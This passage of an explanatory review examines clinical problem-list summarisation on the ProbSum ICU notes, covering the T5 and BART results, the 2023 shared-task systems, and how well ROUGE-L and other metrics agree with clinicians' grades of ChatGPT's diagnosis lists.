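|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline extractor | ROUGE-L | 34.45 | 12.31 | 9.49 |
| T5 | ROUGE-L | 32.77 | 13.68 | 10.40 |
| T5, concept masking, synonyms | ROUGE-L | 32.82 | 15.76 | 13.28 |
| Baseline extractor | Concept F-score | 38.97 | 34.23 | 33.16 |
| T5 | Concept F-score | 41.73 | 36.10 | 35.08 |
| T5, concept masking, synonyms | Concept F-score | 43.16 | 37.74 | 35.10 |

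Plain T5's ROUGE-L fell from 32.77 on explicit problems to 13.68 on direct and 10.40 on indirect ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to the increasing need for inference. This seems at least partly right, because the Assessment often does not contain the indirect problems. One patient's abdominal pain may appear only in the Subjective part, and another's pneumothorax (air around the lung) only in an imaging report. A model given only the Assessment can at best guess such problems.

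But inference cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the direct problems do appear in the Assessment, and the baseline, which infers nothing, fell just as steeply. The subsets also differ in wording. An extractor picked out the explicit problems as short terms, such as "cirrhosis", while the direct and indirect ones are in the doctor's own phrasing, such as "ETOH cirrhosis" (ETOH is alcohol). Plain T5's concept F-score, which mostly ignores phrasing, fell only 16%, from 41.73 to 35.08, while its ROUGE-L fell 68%.

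The baseline also had an advantage on explicit problems, because the same program defined those problems and produced the baseline's output. The baseline should have found nearly all of them and lost points mainly for listing other concepts too. No version of T5 or BART beat its ROUGE-L score on these problems.

Concept masking helped most on indirect problems, where the Assessment helped least. It raised ROUGE-L on these by 2.88 points over plain T5, but barely raised it on explicit problems. The paper reports a gain of 5.22 points over the baseline on direct problems, but the scores it gives, 15.76 and 12.31, differ by only 3.45.

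### Omissions and additions in the two best examples

Every trained model had lower ROUGE-L recall than the baseline, so its output contained less of the reference lists' wording. The models must have replaced some of the missing words with synonyms, but Gao and colleagues read the result as limited coverage, and the sample outputs support this reading. Concept masking raised precision by 5 to 12 points over the baseline, so T5 improved by writing fewer irrelevant words rather than by finding more problems. A software setting that stopped the models from repeating any pair of tokens may have added to the omissions, because a list that already contained "acute renal failure" could not also contain "chronic renal failure".

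Gao and colleagues print two outputs from T5 with concept masking, which an intensive-care physician analysed. They say they "cherry-picked" the outputs, so these show the model at its best.

In the first example, an 81-year-old man with coronary artery disease (CAD), hypertension (HTN) and chronic kidney disease came to hospital with cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, and went to intensive care with low blood pressure. His reference problem list was "Cholangitis; CAD; HTN; AoCRF", where AoCRF means acute on chronic renal failure. T5 wrote "cad; htn; cholangitis; hypotension; heparin; cholecystitis; dvt".

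T5 listed three of the four reference problems but left out the kidney failure, although the Assessment mentions chronic kidney disease. It also added a drug, heparin, and two diagnoses that are not in the Assessment, cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) and DVT (a clot in a deep vein). Cholecystitis and cholangitis have similar spellings and affect nearby parts of the body. Heparin and DVT may come from the extra pre-training, because intensive-care Plans often include a routine line about heparin to prevent DVT. A doctor who trusted the DVT entry would think that the patient had a clot.

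The Assessment gives hypotension as the reason for intensive care, and the paper treats it as a correct active problem. But it is not on the reference list, so ROUGE-L counts it as an error, just like the DVT. The model's list scores 36 out of 100 on ROUGE-L because only "cad htn" appears in the same order in both texts. With a perfect extractor, its concept F-score would be 55.

The second patient was an 81-year-old woman on dialysis whose heart attack had been treated with coronary stents. Her reference list contained the heart attack, hypertension, chronic renal failure and "HL" (high blood fats). T5 wrote "esrd; htn; cad; admitted senna chf exacerbation".

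The paper calls "cad" a good inference because the Assessment never uses the term but the stents imply it. "Esrd", end-stage renal disease, is a fair match for chronic renal failure. But the heart attack and the high blood fats are missing, and the output lists senna, a laxative, as a problem. T5 also listed a "chf exacerbation", a worsening of heart failure, without marking it as past, though it had happened a month earlier. The output's ROUGE-L score is 14 because "htn" is the only word it shares with the reference. So even the two examples the paper chose contain omitted problems, invented problems and a past problem with the wrong status.

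### Invented text and copied laboratory values

An appendix shows what four of the models wrote for the same patient, a 37-year-old man with alcoholism who arrived drunk and then went into withdrawal. The reference list was "ETOH intoxication; Elevated lipase". None of the models mentioned lipase, an enzyme from the pancreas, and they could hardly have done so with this input, because the Assessment does not mention it.

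Plain T5 copied nearly the whole Assessment instead of writing a list, and T5 with random masking copied most of it. BART also repeated most of it, then added that the patient had a drug addiction and was "the only person in the state of Alabama with alcohol dependence". The team found other BART output unrelated to medicine. BART's original training on general text may explain why it added such text, though T5 was also trained on general text and did not do so here.

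The added drug addiction is more worrying than the sentence about Alabama, which any reader would recognise as nonsense. Drug addiction is plausible in a man with alcoholism and could be repeated in his later notes.

T5 with concept masking generated "history alcoholism history history of dts/withdrawal seizures admissions alcohol abuse history". This is barely readable, but everything in it comes from the Assessment. Its ROUGE-L is 0 because it shares no word with the reference list. BART's output scores about 3 because it contains "intoxication", which is in the reference list, even though it also includes an invented addiction.

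In a further experiment, the team also gave T5 the Objective part of the notes. The scores were "too low to report", even though diagnoses such as anaemia often rest on the laboratory values in that part. T5 often copied lines of measurements instead of naming diagnoses. For a patient whose reference list was coronary artery disease and ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic heart rhythm), it wrote "LVEF-34% - LVEF:36%". LVEF is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and these values are abnormally low.

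For another patient, with acute respiratory distress, heart failure and two other problems, T5 copied a line of blood-gas results that included a pH of 7.25, which is too acidic, and a carbon dioxide pressure of 72, which is too high. In both cases T5 picked out important numbers but did not name a diagnosis, and the numbers alone do not establish one. A low LVEF, for example, has several possible causes and does not show that the patient's heart had fibrillated. By the definitions used here, these outputs omit every problem on the list, although they invent nothing. The paper prints only these two outputs, so it does not show how common the pattern was.

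The 512-token limit probably hurt performance further here, though it hardly mattered in the main experiments, where the input was far shorter. *Clinical Text Summarization*, a later study that used the ProbSum notes, reports that they average more than 1,000 tokens and contain many unlabelled numbers. The Objective part alone is about 700 tokens, judging by the section lengths in the annotated collection. The team put the Assessment first, followed by the other two parts, so the software usually cut off the end of the Objective part. T5 could not, for example, have inferred anaemia from a haemoglobin value in the missing text.

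Newer benchmarks test more directly whether a model can infer diagnoses from measurements. In *EHRStruct* (2025), one task gives a model a table of intensive-care laboratory results, such as a white-cell count of 30.2 and a haemoglobin of 8.6, and asks for a 0 or a 1 for each of ten diseases, so the wording of a diagnosis cannot affect the score. *RealICU* (2026) keeps the free-text list of acute problems, but the model must also cite the recorded events that support each one. Under that rule, T5 could use the line of blood-gas results as evidence but would still have to name the problem.

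## The 2023 shared task ranked by ROUGE-L

In ProbSum, the 2023 competition, other research groups tried to improve on the T5 results. The competition ranked systems by ROUGE-L, and the winning system used the same score to choose among its own candidate lists. Its F1 was 32.77 out of 100, and Gao and colleagues concluded in their overview that the task was "far from solved".

### A new test set and eight teams

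The organisers used all 765 of the medical students' notes as training data. A critical care physician annotated another 237 MIMIC-III notes as a test set, with only one note per patient to avoid repeated text. The overview mentions no second annotator for these notes, so it is unclear how much another physician would have agreed with the reference lists.

According to the dataset's official page, *BioNLP Workshop 2023 Shared Task 1A* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023), the teams got the training data in January and the test notes on 13 April, a week before the deadline. They uploaded their lists to a website that calculated ROUGE-L. Each user could submit up to 30 runs, and the eight teams submitted 164 in total. The table gives each team's best run.

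| Team | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge (CUED) | 41.69 | 30.51 | 32.77 |
| University of Manchester (PULSAR) | 44.30 | 27.18 | 31.14 |
| Pune Institute of Computer Technology | 41.39 | 22.96 | 27.44 |
| Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya | 32.86 | 24.79 | 25.92 |
| Sungkyunkwan University | 34.44 | 19.55 | 22.39 |
| Deakin University | 28.66 | 19.11 | 20.84 |
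| University of Limerick | 39.44 | 15.18 | 19.67 |
| Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México | 11.88 | 13.37 | 11.83 |

The overview's text gives Manchester's F1 as 31.44. *PULSAR*, the Manchester team's paper (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), reports 31.14 for the run with the same precision and recall, so 31.44 is probably a typo.

Gao and colleagues also write that no team included or consulted a medical professional, based on a survey that only four of the eight teams answered. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), whose Deakin team did not answer it, report in *DeakinNLP at ProbSum 2023* that they asked a medical expert to compare some of their output, though apparently only after they had built their systems.

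### Why precision was higher than recall

Precision was higher than recall for seven of the eight teams. This looks like a sign of omission, but it is mostly a matter of length. For a single note, ROUGE-L precision and recall have the same numerator, so dividing one by the other gives:

precision / recall = (words in the reference list) / (words in the output)

Precision is therefore higher than recall whenever the model's list has fewer words than the reference list. The ratio of Cambridge's average precision to its average recall is 1.37, which suggests that the reference lists were about a third longer than the team's. Limerick's ratio is 2.6.

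A short list may well have left problems out. Cambridge's recall of 30.51 means that about 70% of the words in an average reference list had no match in the team's list. But synonyms, a different order or less descriptive detail can also lower recall, even when the list is complete.

The change of annotator may have added to the gap. The reference lists in the training data averaged 10.5 words, and a fine-tuned model learns to write lists of about that length. Li and colleagues report that the test lists differed significantly in length, but not whether they were longer or shorter. If the physician marked longer phrases than the students had, recall would fall even for a model that found every problem. Settling this would require a problem-by-problem comparison of the lists, which the overview does not report.

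Ranking by F1 can also favour a system that leaves more out. One of Manchester's other models had a recall of 32.05, higher than the winner's, but its precision was 25.67 and its F1 was 25.43, which would have placed it fifth. A doctor who worries more about a missed diagnosis than an unnecessary one might have preferred it, although longer lists tend to raise recall whether or not the extra problems are right.

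### How the Cambridge system chose a list

Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues (2023), in *CUED at ProbSum 2023*, describe the winning system. They started from Clinical-T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter version of T5 that other researchers had trained on hospital notes. A single model fine-tuned on only 765 examples can learn chance patterns in the training data, so the team fine-tuned many models and combined them. Nine models received only the Assessment, and nine received both the Assessment and the Subjective part. Within each group, the models differed only in the random seed used to batch the training examples.

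The team first combined models token by token. At each position in the list, the software averages the probabilities from M models:

p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose three models have written "acute" and give "renal" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 as the next word, and "respiratory" 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The averages are 0.5 for "renal" and 0.4 for "respiratory", so "renal" is the more likely next word even though the third model gives "respiratory" a much higher probability. All three models then continue from the same text.

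Different groups of models produce different finished lists. To choose one, the software treats each list in turn as the output and all the lists as references, and keeps the list with the highest total ROUGE-L:

y* = the candidate y that maximises Σₙ ROUGE-L(y, yₙ)

This is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The candidates serve as references for one another, so the method needs no human-written reference list. The following table applies it to three made-up candidates for the 72-year-old man with the GI bleed.

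| Candidate | Total ROUGE-L with the other two | ROUGE-L with the real reference list |
|---|---|---|
| "GI bleed; acute renal failure" | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| "GI bleed; renal failure" | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| "GI bleed; SVC syndrome; rectal CA" | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The software would choose "GI bleed; renal failure", the worst of the three when compared with the real reference list. It would discard the blocked vein and the cancer because only one candidate mentioned them. It would also discard a stroke if only one model had invented it, which is the benefit Manakul and colleagues hoped for.

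On the real test notes, choosing by agreement raised both precision and recall, so it did not make the lists less complete by this measure.

| Cambridge system on the test notes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Assessment alone (average of nine) | 40.11 | 27.68 | 29.84 |
| Nine such models, averaged token by token | 41.09 | 28.37 | 30.50 |
| Nine such models, list chosen by agreement | 40.96 | 28.91 | 30.72 |
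| Averaged pair, one model of each kind (average result) | 39.51 | 29.66 | 31.17 |
| Nine averaged pairs, list chosen by agreement | 41.16 | 30.16 | 32.31 |
| Winning entry | 41.69 | 30.51 | 32.77 |

Combined models therefore scored about three points higher than a typical single model. The winning entry combined models in more stages than the others did. The team took six systems it had already submitted to the leaderboard, chose among their lists by agreement, and then repeated the process with the chosen list and lists from two new ensembles.

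### Optimising the ranking score

Manakul and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure agreement because earlier work on machine translation had found the best results when the selection score matched the evaluation score. One of the six older systems also used ROUGE-L in training. The software sampled a list from the model and raised that list's probability if it scored higher than the model's usual output. The team reports only a marginal gain.

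Aiming for a high ROUGE-L score made sense because it decided the ranking, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Choosing the most typical of several lists favours typical wording, order and length, all of which raise ROUGE-L. The chosen list may also have better diagnoses, since a problem that many models find is more likely to be real. The Cambridge paper reports only ROUGE scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the three-point gain came from diagnosis and how much from phrasing. The same procedure could have used the concept F-score, which would at least have favoured lists that agreed on diagnoses.

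Teams could also have optimised for the test set through the leaderboard, since a team that sees its score after each run can keep the variants that happen to suit those 237 notes. Cambridge's reuse of earlier submissions could have had this effect, but it was probably small, because the simpler combination of nine pairs scored within half a point of the winning entry.

Deakin's comparison suggests that ROUGE-L can track a clinical reader's preference only loosely. Liu and colleagues built a simple extractor that looked for frequent UMLS concepts and dropped negated ones, and they also fine-tuned a small T5. On the test notes, the extractor scored 4.3 and T5 scored 20.8. The medical expert read both outputs for 50 randomly chosen notes and preferred T5's in 60% of cases and the extractor's in 40%.

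The paper takes this as confirmation that T5 was better, but a split of 30 votes to 20 could easily occur by chance if the two were equally good. The expert only chose between the outputs, so both could have been poor, and the paper doesn't count the errors in either. The one comparison it prints is about relevance. The extractor included "obesity" and "oxygen", which were not key information, while T5 wrote "SOB" (shortness of breath) and "CAD".

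### What a model can score without a note

The Cambridge team also ran several controls on the training notes using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the notes into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. In the most revealing control, the team fine-tuned Clinical-T5-Large on the reference lists with no note as input.

| Input to Clinical-T5-Large | ROUGE-L F1 |
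|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.24 |
| Objective part | 13.27 |
| Subjective part | 16.81 |
| Assessment | 30.02 |
| Assessment and Subjective | 31.03 |
| Assessment, Subjective and Objective | 31.28 |

A model with no input must write much the same list for every patient, but it can still score 9.24 because the same diagnoses recur in intensive care. In the ProbSum test set, the ten most common diagnoses were anaemia, atrial fibrillation, acute renal failure, septicaemia, sepsis, respiratory failure, hypertension, congestive heart failure, thrombocytopenia (too few platelets) and pneumonia.

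A model can average 9.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L with very few correct guesses. Suppose it always wrote "anemia; hypertension; acute renal failure", which is five words, and every reference list had ten words. A single matching word would give an F1 of 2/15, or 13.3 out of 100. If one word matched in 70% of the notes and none matched in the rest, the average would be 9.3. The matching word need not be a diagnosis, since "failure" also matches "respiratory failure". For most patients, such a list would contain invented problems and omit nearly all the problems that mattered.

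A model given the note can replace a bad guess with something better, so the control does not show that guessing accounts for nearly a third of the 30.02 that the model scored with the Assessment. But the model may still list common diagnoses when the note is unclear, and ROUGE-L cannot distinguish a correct guess of "hypertension" from a diagnosis that the model found in the text. With the Objective part, including all its laboratory values, the model scored only four points more than with no note.

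The models that the team prompted without fine-tuning read the Assessment but scored only 1.96 to 4.37, below the model with no input. These were open models from 2021 and 2022 with at most 30 billion parameters, because the MIMIC data agreement ruled out sending notes to ChatGPT. The prompts asked for a summary, or for a summary of one or two words, but never for a list of problems, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the patients. They mainly show that a generic problem list scores higher on ROUGE-L than a summary of the actual patient in the wrong format.

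Another control estimated how well a system could do by copying whole sentences. A program with access to the reference list added sentences from the note one at a time, as long as each improved ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order. Its ROUGE-L was 22.74, below the 24.82 of a fine-tuned T5-Base, a smaller general model. The program's score is only an approximate ceiling for copying, because it chose sentences by ROUGE-1 rather than ROUGE-L and stopped once no single sentence helped.

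Even the best scores were low, partly because ROUGE-L penalises extra words and differences in order. The Assessment of the 72-year-old man names his rectal cancer, SVC syndrome and diarrhoea and describes his bleeding, but copying it in full would score only about 10, because most of its 23 words are not in the reference list and the problems come in a different order. Copying shorter phrases can score higher. The fourth-placed team, from Catalonia, extracted keywords with a BERT model and scored 25.92 on the test notes.

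### PULSAR's gains mostly disappeared on the test notes

Li and colleagues at Manchester started from the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of Flan-T5, a T5 with extra training on instructions for many tasks. Like Gao and colleagues in 2022, they pre-trained the model further on MIMIC-III progress notes with the medical terms hidden. They found the terms with QuickUMLS and a second program trained on annotated clinical text. If neither found a term in a sentence, the software sometimes hid the whole sentence.

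They also had another language model, BioMedLM, paraphrase Assessments to make about 1,000 extra training examples. One original describes a 67-year-old man with coronary artery disease and a stent who had rectal bleeding and low blood pressure after a polyp was removed. The paraphrase leaves out the stent and adds that the low blood pressure came "after undergoing preparation". The team discarded the 85% of paraphrases that scored lowest for similarity to the original, but a similarity score can miss errors like these. If a paraphrase drops a diagnosis that is still on the reference list, training on the pair may teach the model to list problems without evidence.

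The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L scores on training notes the team held back for validation and on the official test notes.

| System | Validation notes | Test notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 25.26 | 30.60 |
| With extra pre-training | 31.32 | 31.14 |
| With extra pre-training and paraphrases | 33.83 | 30.48 |

The two additions raised the score by 8.57 points on the validation notes, but on the test notes the full system did slightly worse than plain Flan-T5. Li and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases help only when the training and test lists are similar, and point out that these lists differ in length. If so, much of the gain came from fitting the students' lists more closely. The paper has no examples of the system's output and no count of omitted or invented problems, so readers cannot tell whether the diagnoses changed.

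Li and colleagues also report that PULSAR beat Clinical-T5-Large by 11.2 points on the test notes. But their Clinical-T5-Large scored 19.92, while Cambridge's single models, apparently fine-tuned from the same starting point, averaged 29.84. Most of the 11.2 points may therefore come from how each team fine-tuned the model.

### Why 32.77 is not a gain of 14 points over 18.80

Gao and colleagues call the winning score a substantial gain over their own best result from 2022, an F1 of 18.80. But they measured the earlier score on 92 of the students' notes, not on the physician's new test set.

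Even on the students' notes, other teams got much higher scores from an ordinary T5. In Cambridge's cross-validation, T5-Base scored 24.82 with the Assessment alone and no clinical pre-training or combining of models, ten points higher than plain T5's 14.82 in 2022. The splits were different, and the fine-tuning and scoring software may have been too. The three points that Cambridge gained by combining models are a safer estimate of progress, because both scores come from the same test notes.

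Pre-training raises a further doubt. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) trained Clinical-T5-Large from scratch on at least 15 passes through the notes in MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. ProbSum's test notes also come from MIMIC-III, so the training data probably included them in full, with the Plans from which the physician took the answers. Lehman and colleagues released the model before the organisers published the test notes, so they could not have known which notes to exclude. PULSAR's extra pre-training also used all the progress notes in MIMIC-III.

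It is hard to say how much this helped. PULSAR's extra pre-training added only 0.54 points on the test notes, which suggests that the model had not memorised many answers in its single pass through the text. Clinical-T5-Large, which had many more passes, beat the general T5-Large by 2.27 points in cross-validation. But those notes were in MIMIC-III too, so the gain could come from a better grasp of clinical language, memory of the notes, or both.

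Notes from another hospital would be a better test. *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?* (Li, Harrigian and colleagues, 2024) compared two clinical T5 models, including Clinical-T5-Large, with general ones. The clinical models were at best slightly better on tasks built from MIMIC-III, and they did worse at detecting stigmatising language about patients in notes from a different hospital system. The study did not test problem lists, but its results suggest that choosing Clinical-T5 might not have helped Cambridge on notes from outside Boston.

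## Clinicians grade ChatGPT's diagnosis lists and test ten automatic metrics

The ProbSum organisers could not tell from ROUGE-L how many of the listed diagnoses were wrong or how many were missing. To judge this for a different model, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI, 2023), Croxford and colleagues had clinicians grade all 768 diagnoses it wrote for 186 ProbSum notes. They then tested whether ten automatic metrics ranked the outputs as the clinicians did.

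### A prompt for the "top three" diagnoses

To comply with the MIMIC data agreement, Croxford and colleagues ran ChatGPT in their institution's Microsoft Azure environment, under an agreement that the service's staff would not review the text. Experts wrote a first prompt, and ChatGPT paraphrased it 50 times. The team chose the version with the lowest perplexity, meaning the wording a language model scored as most probable, and also checked how consistent the answers were.

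In the final prompt, the researchers asked ChatGPT for "the top three direct and indirect, differential diagnoses", followed by the reasoning behind them. The prompt included the Subjective and Assessment parts of the note and several worked examples from the training data. ChatGPT did not receive the Objective part, which contains the laboratory values.

The request could mean three diagnoses in total or three of each kind, and ChatGPT wrote 4.1 per note on average. The word "differential" adds a second ambiguity. A differential diagnosis is a candidate explanation that the doctor has not yet confirmed or excluded, while the ProbSum reference lists contain problems the doctor had already named in the Plan. A model that followed the prompt closely could therefore write a sensible list that differed from the reference.

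### Five questions for the graders

The rubric is partly based on the revised Safer Dx instrument, a questionnaire for finding diagnostic errors in patient records. Two senior physicians tried out drafts of the rubric. Some questions apply to each diagnosis and others to the whole list. The graders skipped a question if an earlier answer made it pointless.

| Question | Applies to | When graders answered it |
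|---|---|---|
| Is it a diagnosis? | Each entry | Always |
| Is it plausible? | Each entry | If it was a diagnosis |
| Is it specific? | Each entry | If it was plausible |
| Is a diagnosis missing? | Whole list | Always |
| Did the note contain enough information to avoid the omission? | Whole list | If a diagnosis was missing |

For the first question, the team used dictionary definitions from UMLS, which describe a diagnosis as the determination of the nature of a disease or condition. The ProbSum reference lists are less strict and include entries such as "elevated lipase", so a model could match that entry word for word and still fail the first question.

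The plausibility question covers invented problems and the harm they could do. The specificity question covers the level of detail. For example, "sepsis from influenza pneumonia" is more specific than "sepsis". An omission is a diagnosis that the model left out but a clinician would have considered, whether or not it is on the reference list. The last question distinguishes omissions where the model missed evidence in the note from those where it never received the evidence.

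The rubric has no separate question for a mislabelled problem. If ChatGPT had written "acute respiratory failure" for the 72-year-old man with the GI bleed, a grader would probably have called it implausible and also counted the kidney failure as an omission. "History of GI bleed" is harder to classify because the diagnosis is plausible but its status is wrong.

Two senior physicians and two other medical professionals compared their grades and settled disagreements until kappa reached at least 0.70. That is a reasonable standard, but it measures agreement after discussion, and they would probably have agreed less if each had graded alone.

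### How the grades become one score

For each output, the team added three averages and divided by 15, the highest possible total:

D = (p + s + o) / 15

Here p is the mean plausibility grade of the entries, s is their mean specificity grade, and o is the mean of the two grades for omission. Each grade goes up to 5. Croxford and colleagues scored skipped questions as zero, so an entry that is not a diagnosis lowers both p and s.

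Suppose a model wrote three entries for the 72-year-old man, one of them a stomach drug, and a grader gave these made-up grades:

| Entry | Plausibility | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| "GI bleed" | 5 | 3 |
| "metastatic rectal cancer" | 5 | 5 |
| "pantoprazole" | 0 (skipped) | 0 (skipped) |
| Mean | 3.33 | 2.67 |

If the two omission grades were 2 and 4, their mean would be 3 and the score would be (3.33 + 2.67 + 3)/15, or 0.60. Without the drug, the means for plausibility and specificity would be 5 and 4, and the score would rise to 0.80.

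Omissions affect only a third of the total score. A list containing only "metastatic rectal cancer" could get 5 for plausibility, 5 for specificity and 1 for omission, which gives 0.73. This is above the study's median of 0.667, even though the man's doctors would be unlikely to accept a list that left out the bleed.

The rule for skipped questions may also have lowered the scores of complete lists. If nothing is missing, graders skip the question about whether the note contained enough information. Taken literally, the rule gives that question a zero, which halves the omission grade and limits a perfect list to 12.5/15, or 0.83. Unless the team treated complete lists differently, some of the best outputs had scores that were too low, and an accurate metric would have disagreed with those scores.

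### Few implausible diagnoses, many incomplete lists

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that counted as diagnoses | 619 of 768 | 80.6% |
| Entries that were plausible | 583 of 768 | 75.9% |
| Entries that were specific or highly specific | 313 of 768 | 40.8% |
| Outputs with no omission | 27 of 186 | 14.5% |

Graders rejected 149 of ChatGPT's 768 entries because they were not diagnoses. They judged 94% of the remaining 619 plausible and rejected only 36 as implausible. By this count, invented diagnoses were much less common than entries of the wrong kind. Just over half of the plausible diagnoses were specific. The percentages for entries all use 768 as the denominator, which makes a quarter of ChatGPT's diagnoses appear implausible.

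Omissions were far more common: 159 of the 186 outputs lacked at least one diagnosis that a clinician would have considered. The prompt caused some of these omissions. The man with the GI bleed has six problems on his reference list, so a model that gave exactly three diagnoses would leave out at least half of them. Graders could also mark a problem as missing when the medical students had left it off the reference list. The 14.5% of outputs with no omissions is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT could have written a complete list if the prompt had asked for one.

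The question about avoidable omissions is a better measure of what the model overlooked. In 26 outputs (14.0%), the missing diagnoses were directly related to the note. In another count of 60, about a third, the paper attributes the omission to "epistemic uncertainty", which seems to mean that the input contained too little information. This leaves at least 73 of the incomplete outputs unexplained.

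ChatGPT's explanations got much better grades than its lists. Their median score was 0.933, and graders found little or no sign of misreading in 94.3% of the 828 sentences. The explanations were weakest in their reasoning, where graders found little or no sign of a wrong step in 74%. A doctor who saw only the explanation might trust the list too much, because an explanation of three diagnoses can be correct without mentioning the fourth.

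These percentages come from one early model with one prompt, and current models are far more capable. The comparison with automatic metrics is less outdated because researchers still use most of those metrics.

### What a rank correlation measures

A metric does not have to give the same numbers as the clinicians to be useful. It only has to put better lists above worse ones. Spearman's correlation, ρ, measures this by ranking the outputs twice, once by the human grade and once by the metric. For n outputs without ties:

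ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an output's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they don't tend to agree or disagree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose clinicians rank five lists A, B, C, D and E from best to worst, and a metric ranks them C, A, D, E and B. The differences in rank are 1, 3, 2, 1 and 1, with the largest for B, which the clinicians ranked second and the metric ranked last. The squares of the differences add up to 16, so ρ is 1 − 96/120, or 0.20.

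Kendall's tau (τ) is the share of pairs of outputs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The five lists make ten pairs, and the rankings agree on six and disagree on four, so τ is also 0.20. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order, which would average 50% if each pair were ordered by a coin toss.

### The ten metrics against the clinicians' grades

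Croxford and colleagues chose the metrics after reviewing 82 papers that together used 105 different ones. Each of the ten they chose compared ChatGPT's output with the ProbSum reference list.

| Metric | Basis | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SapBERT score | Token vectors, UMLS names | 0.185 | 0.122 |
| UMLS Scorer | Vectors for UMLS concepts | 0.137 | 0.097 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared words | 0.113 | 0.076 |
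| clinicalBERT score | Token vectors, MIMIC-III notes | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| Concept F-score | Shared UMLS codes | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| PubMedBERT score | Token vectors, research abstracts | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| COMET | Model trained to grade text | −0.033 | −0.024 |
| COMET, ProbSum training | The same, with ProbSum examples | −0.077 | −0.052 |
| clinicalBART score | Probability of the output given the reference | −0.171 | −0.116 |
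| clinicalBLEURT | Model trained to grade text, clinical notes | −0.176 | −0.119 |

The SapBERT score agreed best with the clinicians, but its τ of 0.122 means that it put about 56% of pairs in the clinicians' order, compared with about 54% for ROUGE-L. No metric was significantly better than ROUGE-L, so the study does not show that adding medical knowledge to a metric helps. The concept F-score did slightly worse than ROUGE-L here, although it looked much fairer in the worked example with a perfect extractor.

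Two metrics tended to give higher scores to the lists that clinicians graded lower, and this tendency was almost as strong as the SapBERT score's tendency to be higher for the better lists. Length may explain this for clinicalBART, which adds up the log probabilities of the output's tokens. Each of these is negative or zero, so extra tokens tend to lower the total. A longer list may get a higher grade from clinicians because it omits less, but its clinicalBART score would tend to be lower.

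The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.180 to 0.189 for the SapBERT score's Spearman correlation, which is far too narrow for 186 outputs. The interval for the score's Pearson correlation, 0.026 to 0.306, is more realistic and ranges from almost no agreement to a moderate amount. The text describes this as the only Pearson interval that excludes zero, but in the paper's table the intervals for clinicalBART and clinicalBLEURT are entirely below zero.

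Croxford and colleagues also cite a Wilcoxon test in support of the SapBERT score, since it found no significant difference between the score's values and the human grades (p = 0.784). The test checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than the other, so a program that gave each list a random number around 0.67 might pass it without distinguishing good lists from bad ones.

The team also compared the metrics with each part of the human grade. The SapBERT score again did best on plausibility, with a Spearman correlation of 0.220, and on specificity, with 0.119. The metrics tracked omission, ChatGPT's most common failure, least well. ROUGE-L had the highest correlation with it, at 0.109.

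### Why the agreement was so weak

Disagreement among the graders can explain only a little of the low correlation. Random error in the grades lowers any correlation with them, and a standard correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the grades' reliability. If the reliability were 0.70, in line with the team's threshold for kappa, the correlation of 0.185 would rise to 0.22 (0.185/0.84).

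The narrow range of quality probably matters more. One model wrote all the lists from one prompt, and half of them scored between 0.547 and 0.744. Ranking lists of similar quality is harder than telling a good list from a line of copied blood-gas results. The same metrics might have agreed better with clinicians if the team had included lists from plain T5 and from a stronger model.

Clinicians could also read the note and accept any diagnosis that fitted it, whereas the metrics only compared ChatGPT's list with a reference list. If ChatGPT correctly inferred a problem missing from the reference list, a clinician could call it plausible and specific, but every metric would count it as an extra. Croxford and colleagues partly blame "substandard references" for the weak correlations. If they are right, a better way of comparing two texts would not solve the problem.

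### Agreement in other studies of clinical text

Later evidence suggests that these correlations are low but not unusual. The systematic review *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record Applications* cites a study of clinical summaries in which ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.22 with completeness and 0.16 with correctness. The correlations for MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, were 0.125 and 0.175. The review lists higher correlations for the conclusions of PET scan reports, including 0.398 for ROUGE-L. Those conclusions may follow a more regular form than daily notes, which would make shared wording a better sign of shared content.

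The closest agreement between automatic metrics and expert grades on summaries of patient records comes from Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. Six open models each summarised 30 patients' records for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan. Experts graded the 180 summaries on six criteria. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.46 with the experts' relevance grades, and BERTScore had a correlation of 0.57.

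*Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, summarised cancer patients' histories for tumour boards, where specialists discuss treatment. Oncologists rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and ROUGE's correlation with their overall rating ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 across four datasets.

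| Texts | Human grade | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's diagnosis lists | Overall accuracy | 0.11 | 0.19 (SapBERT version) |
| Clinical summaries in the review | Completeness | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Clinical summaries in the review | Correctness | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summaries for a radiologist | Recall | 0.40 | 0.53 |
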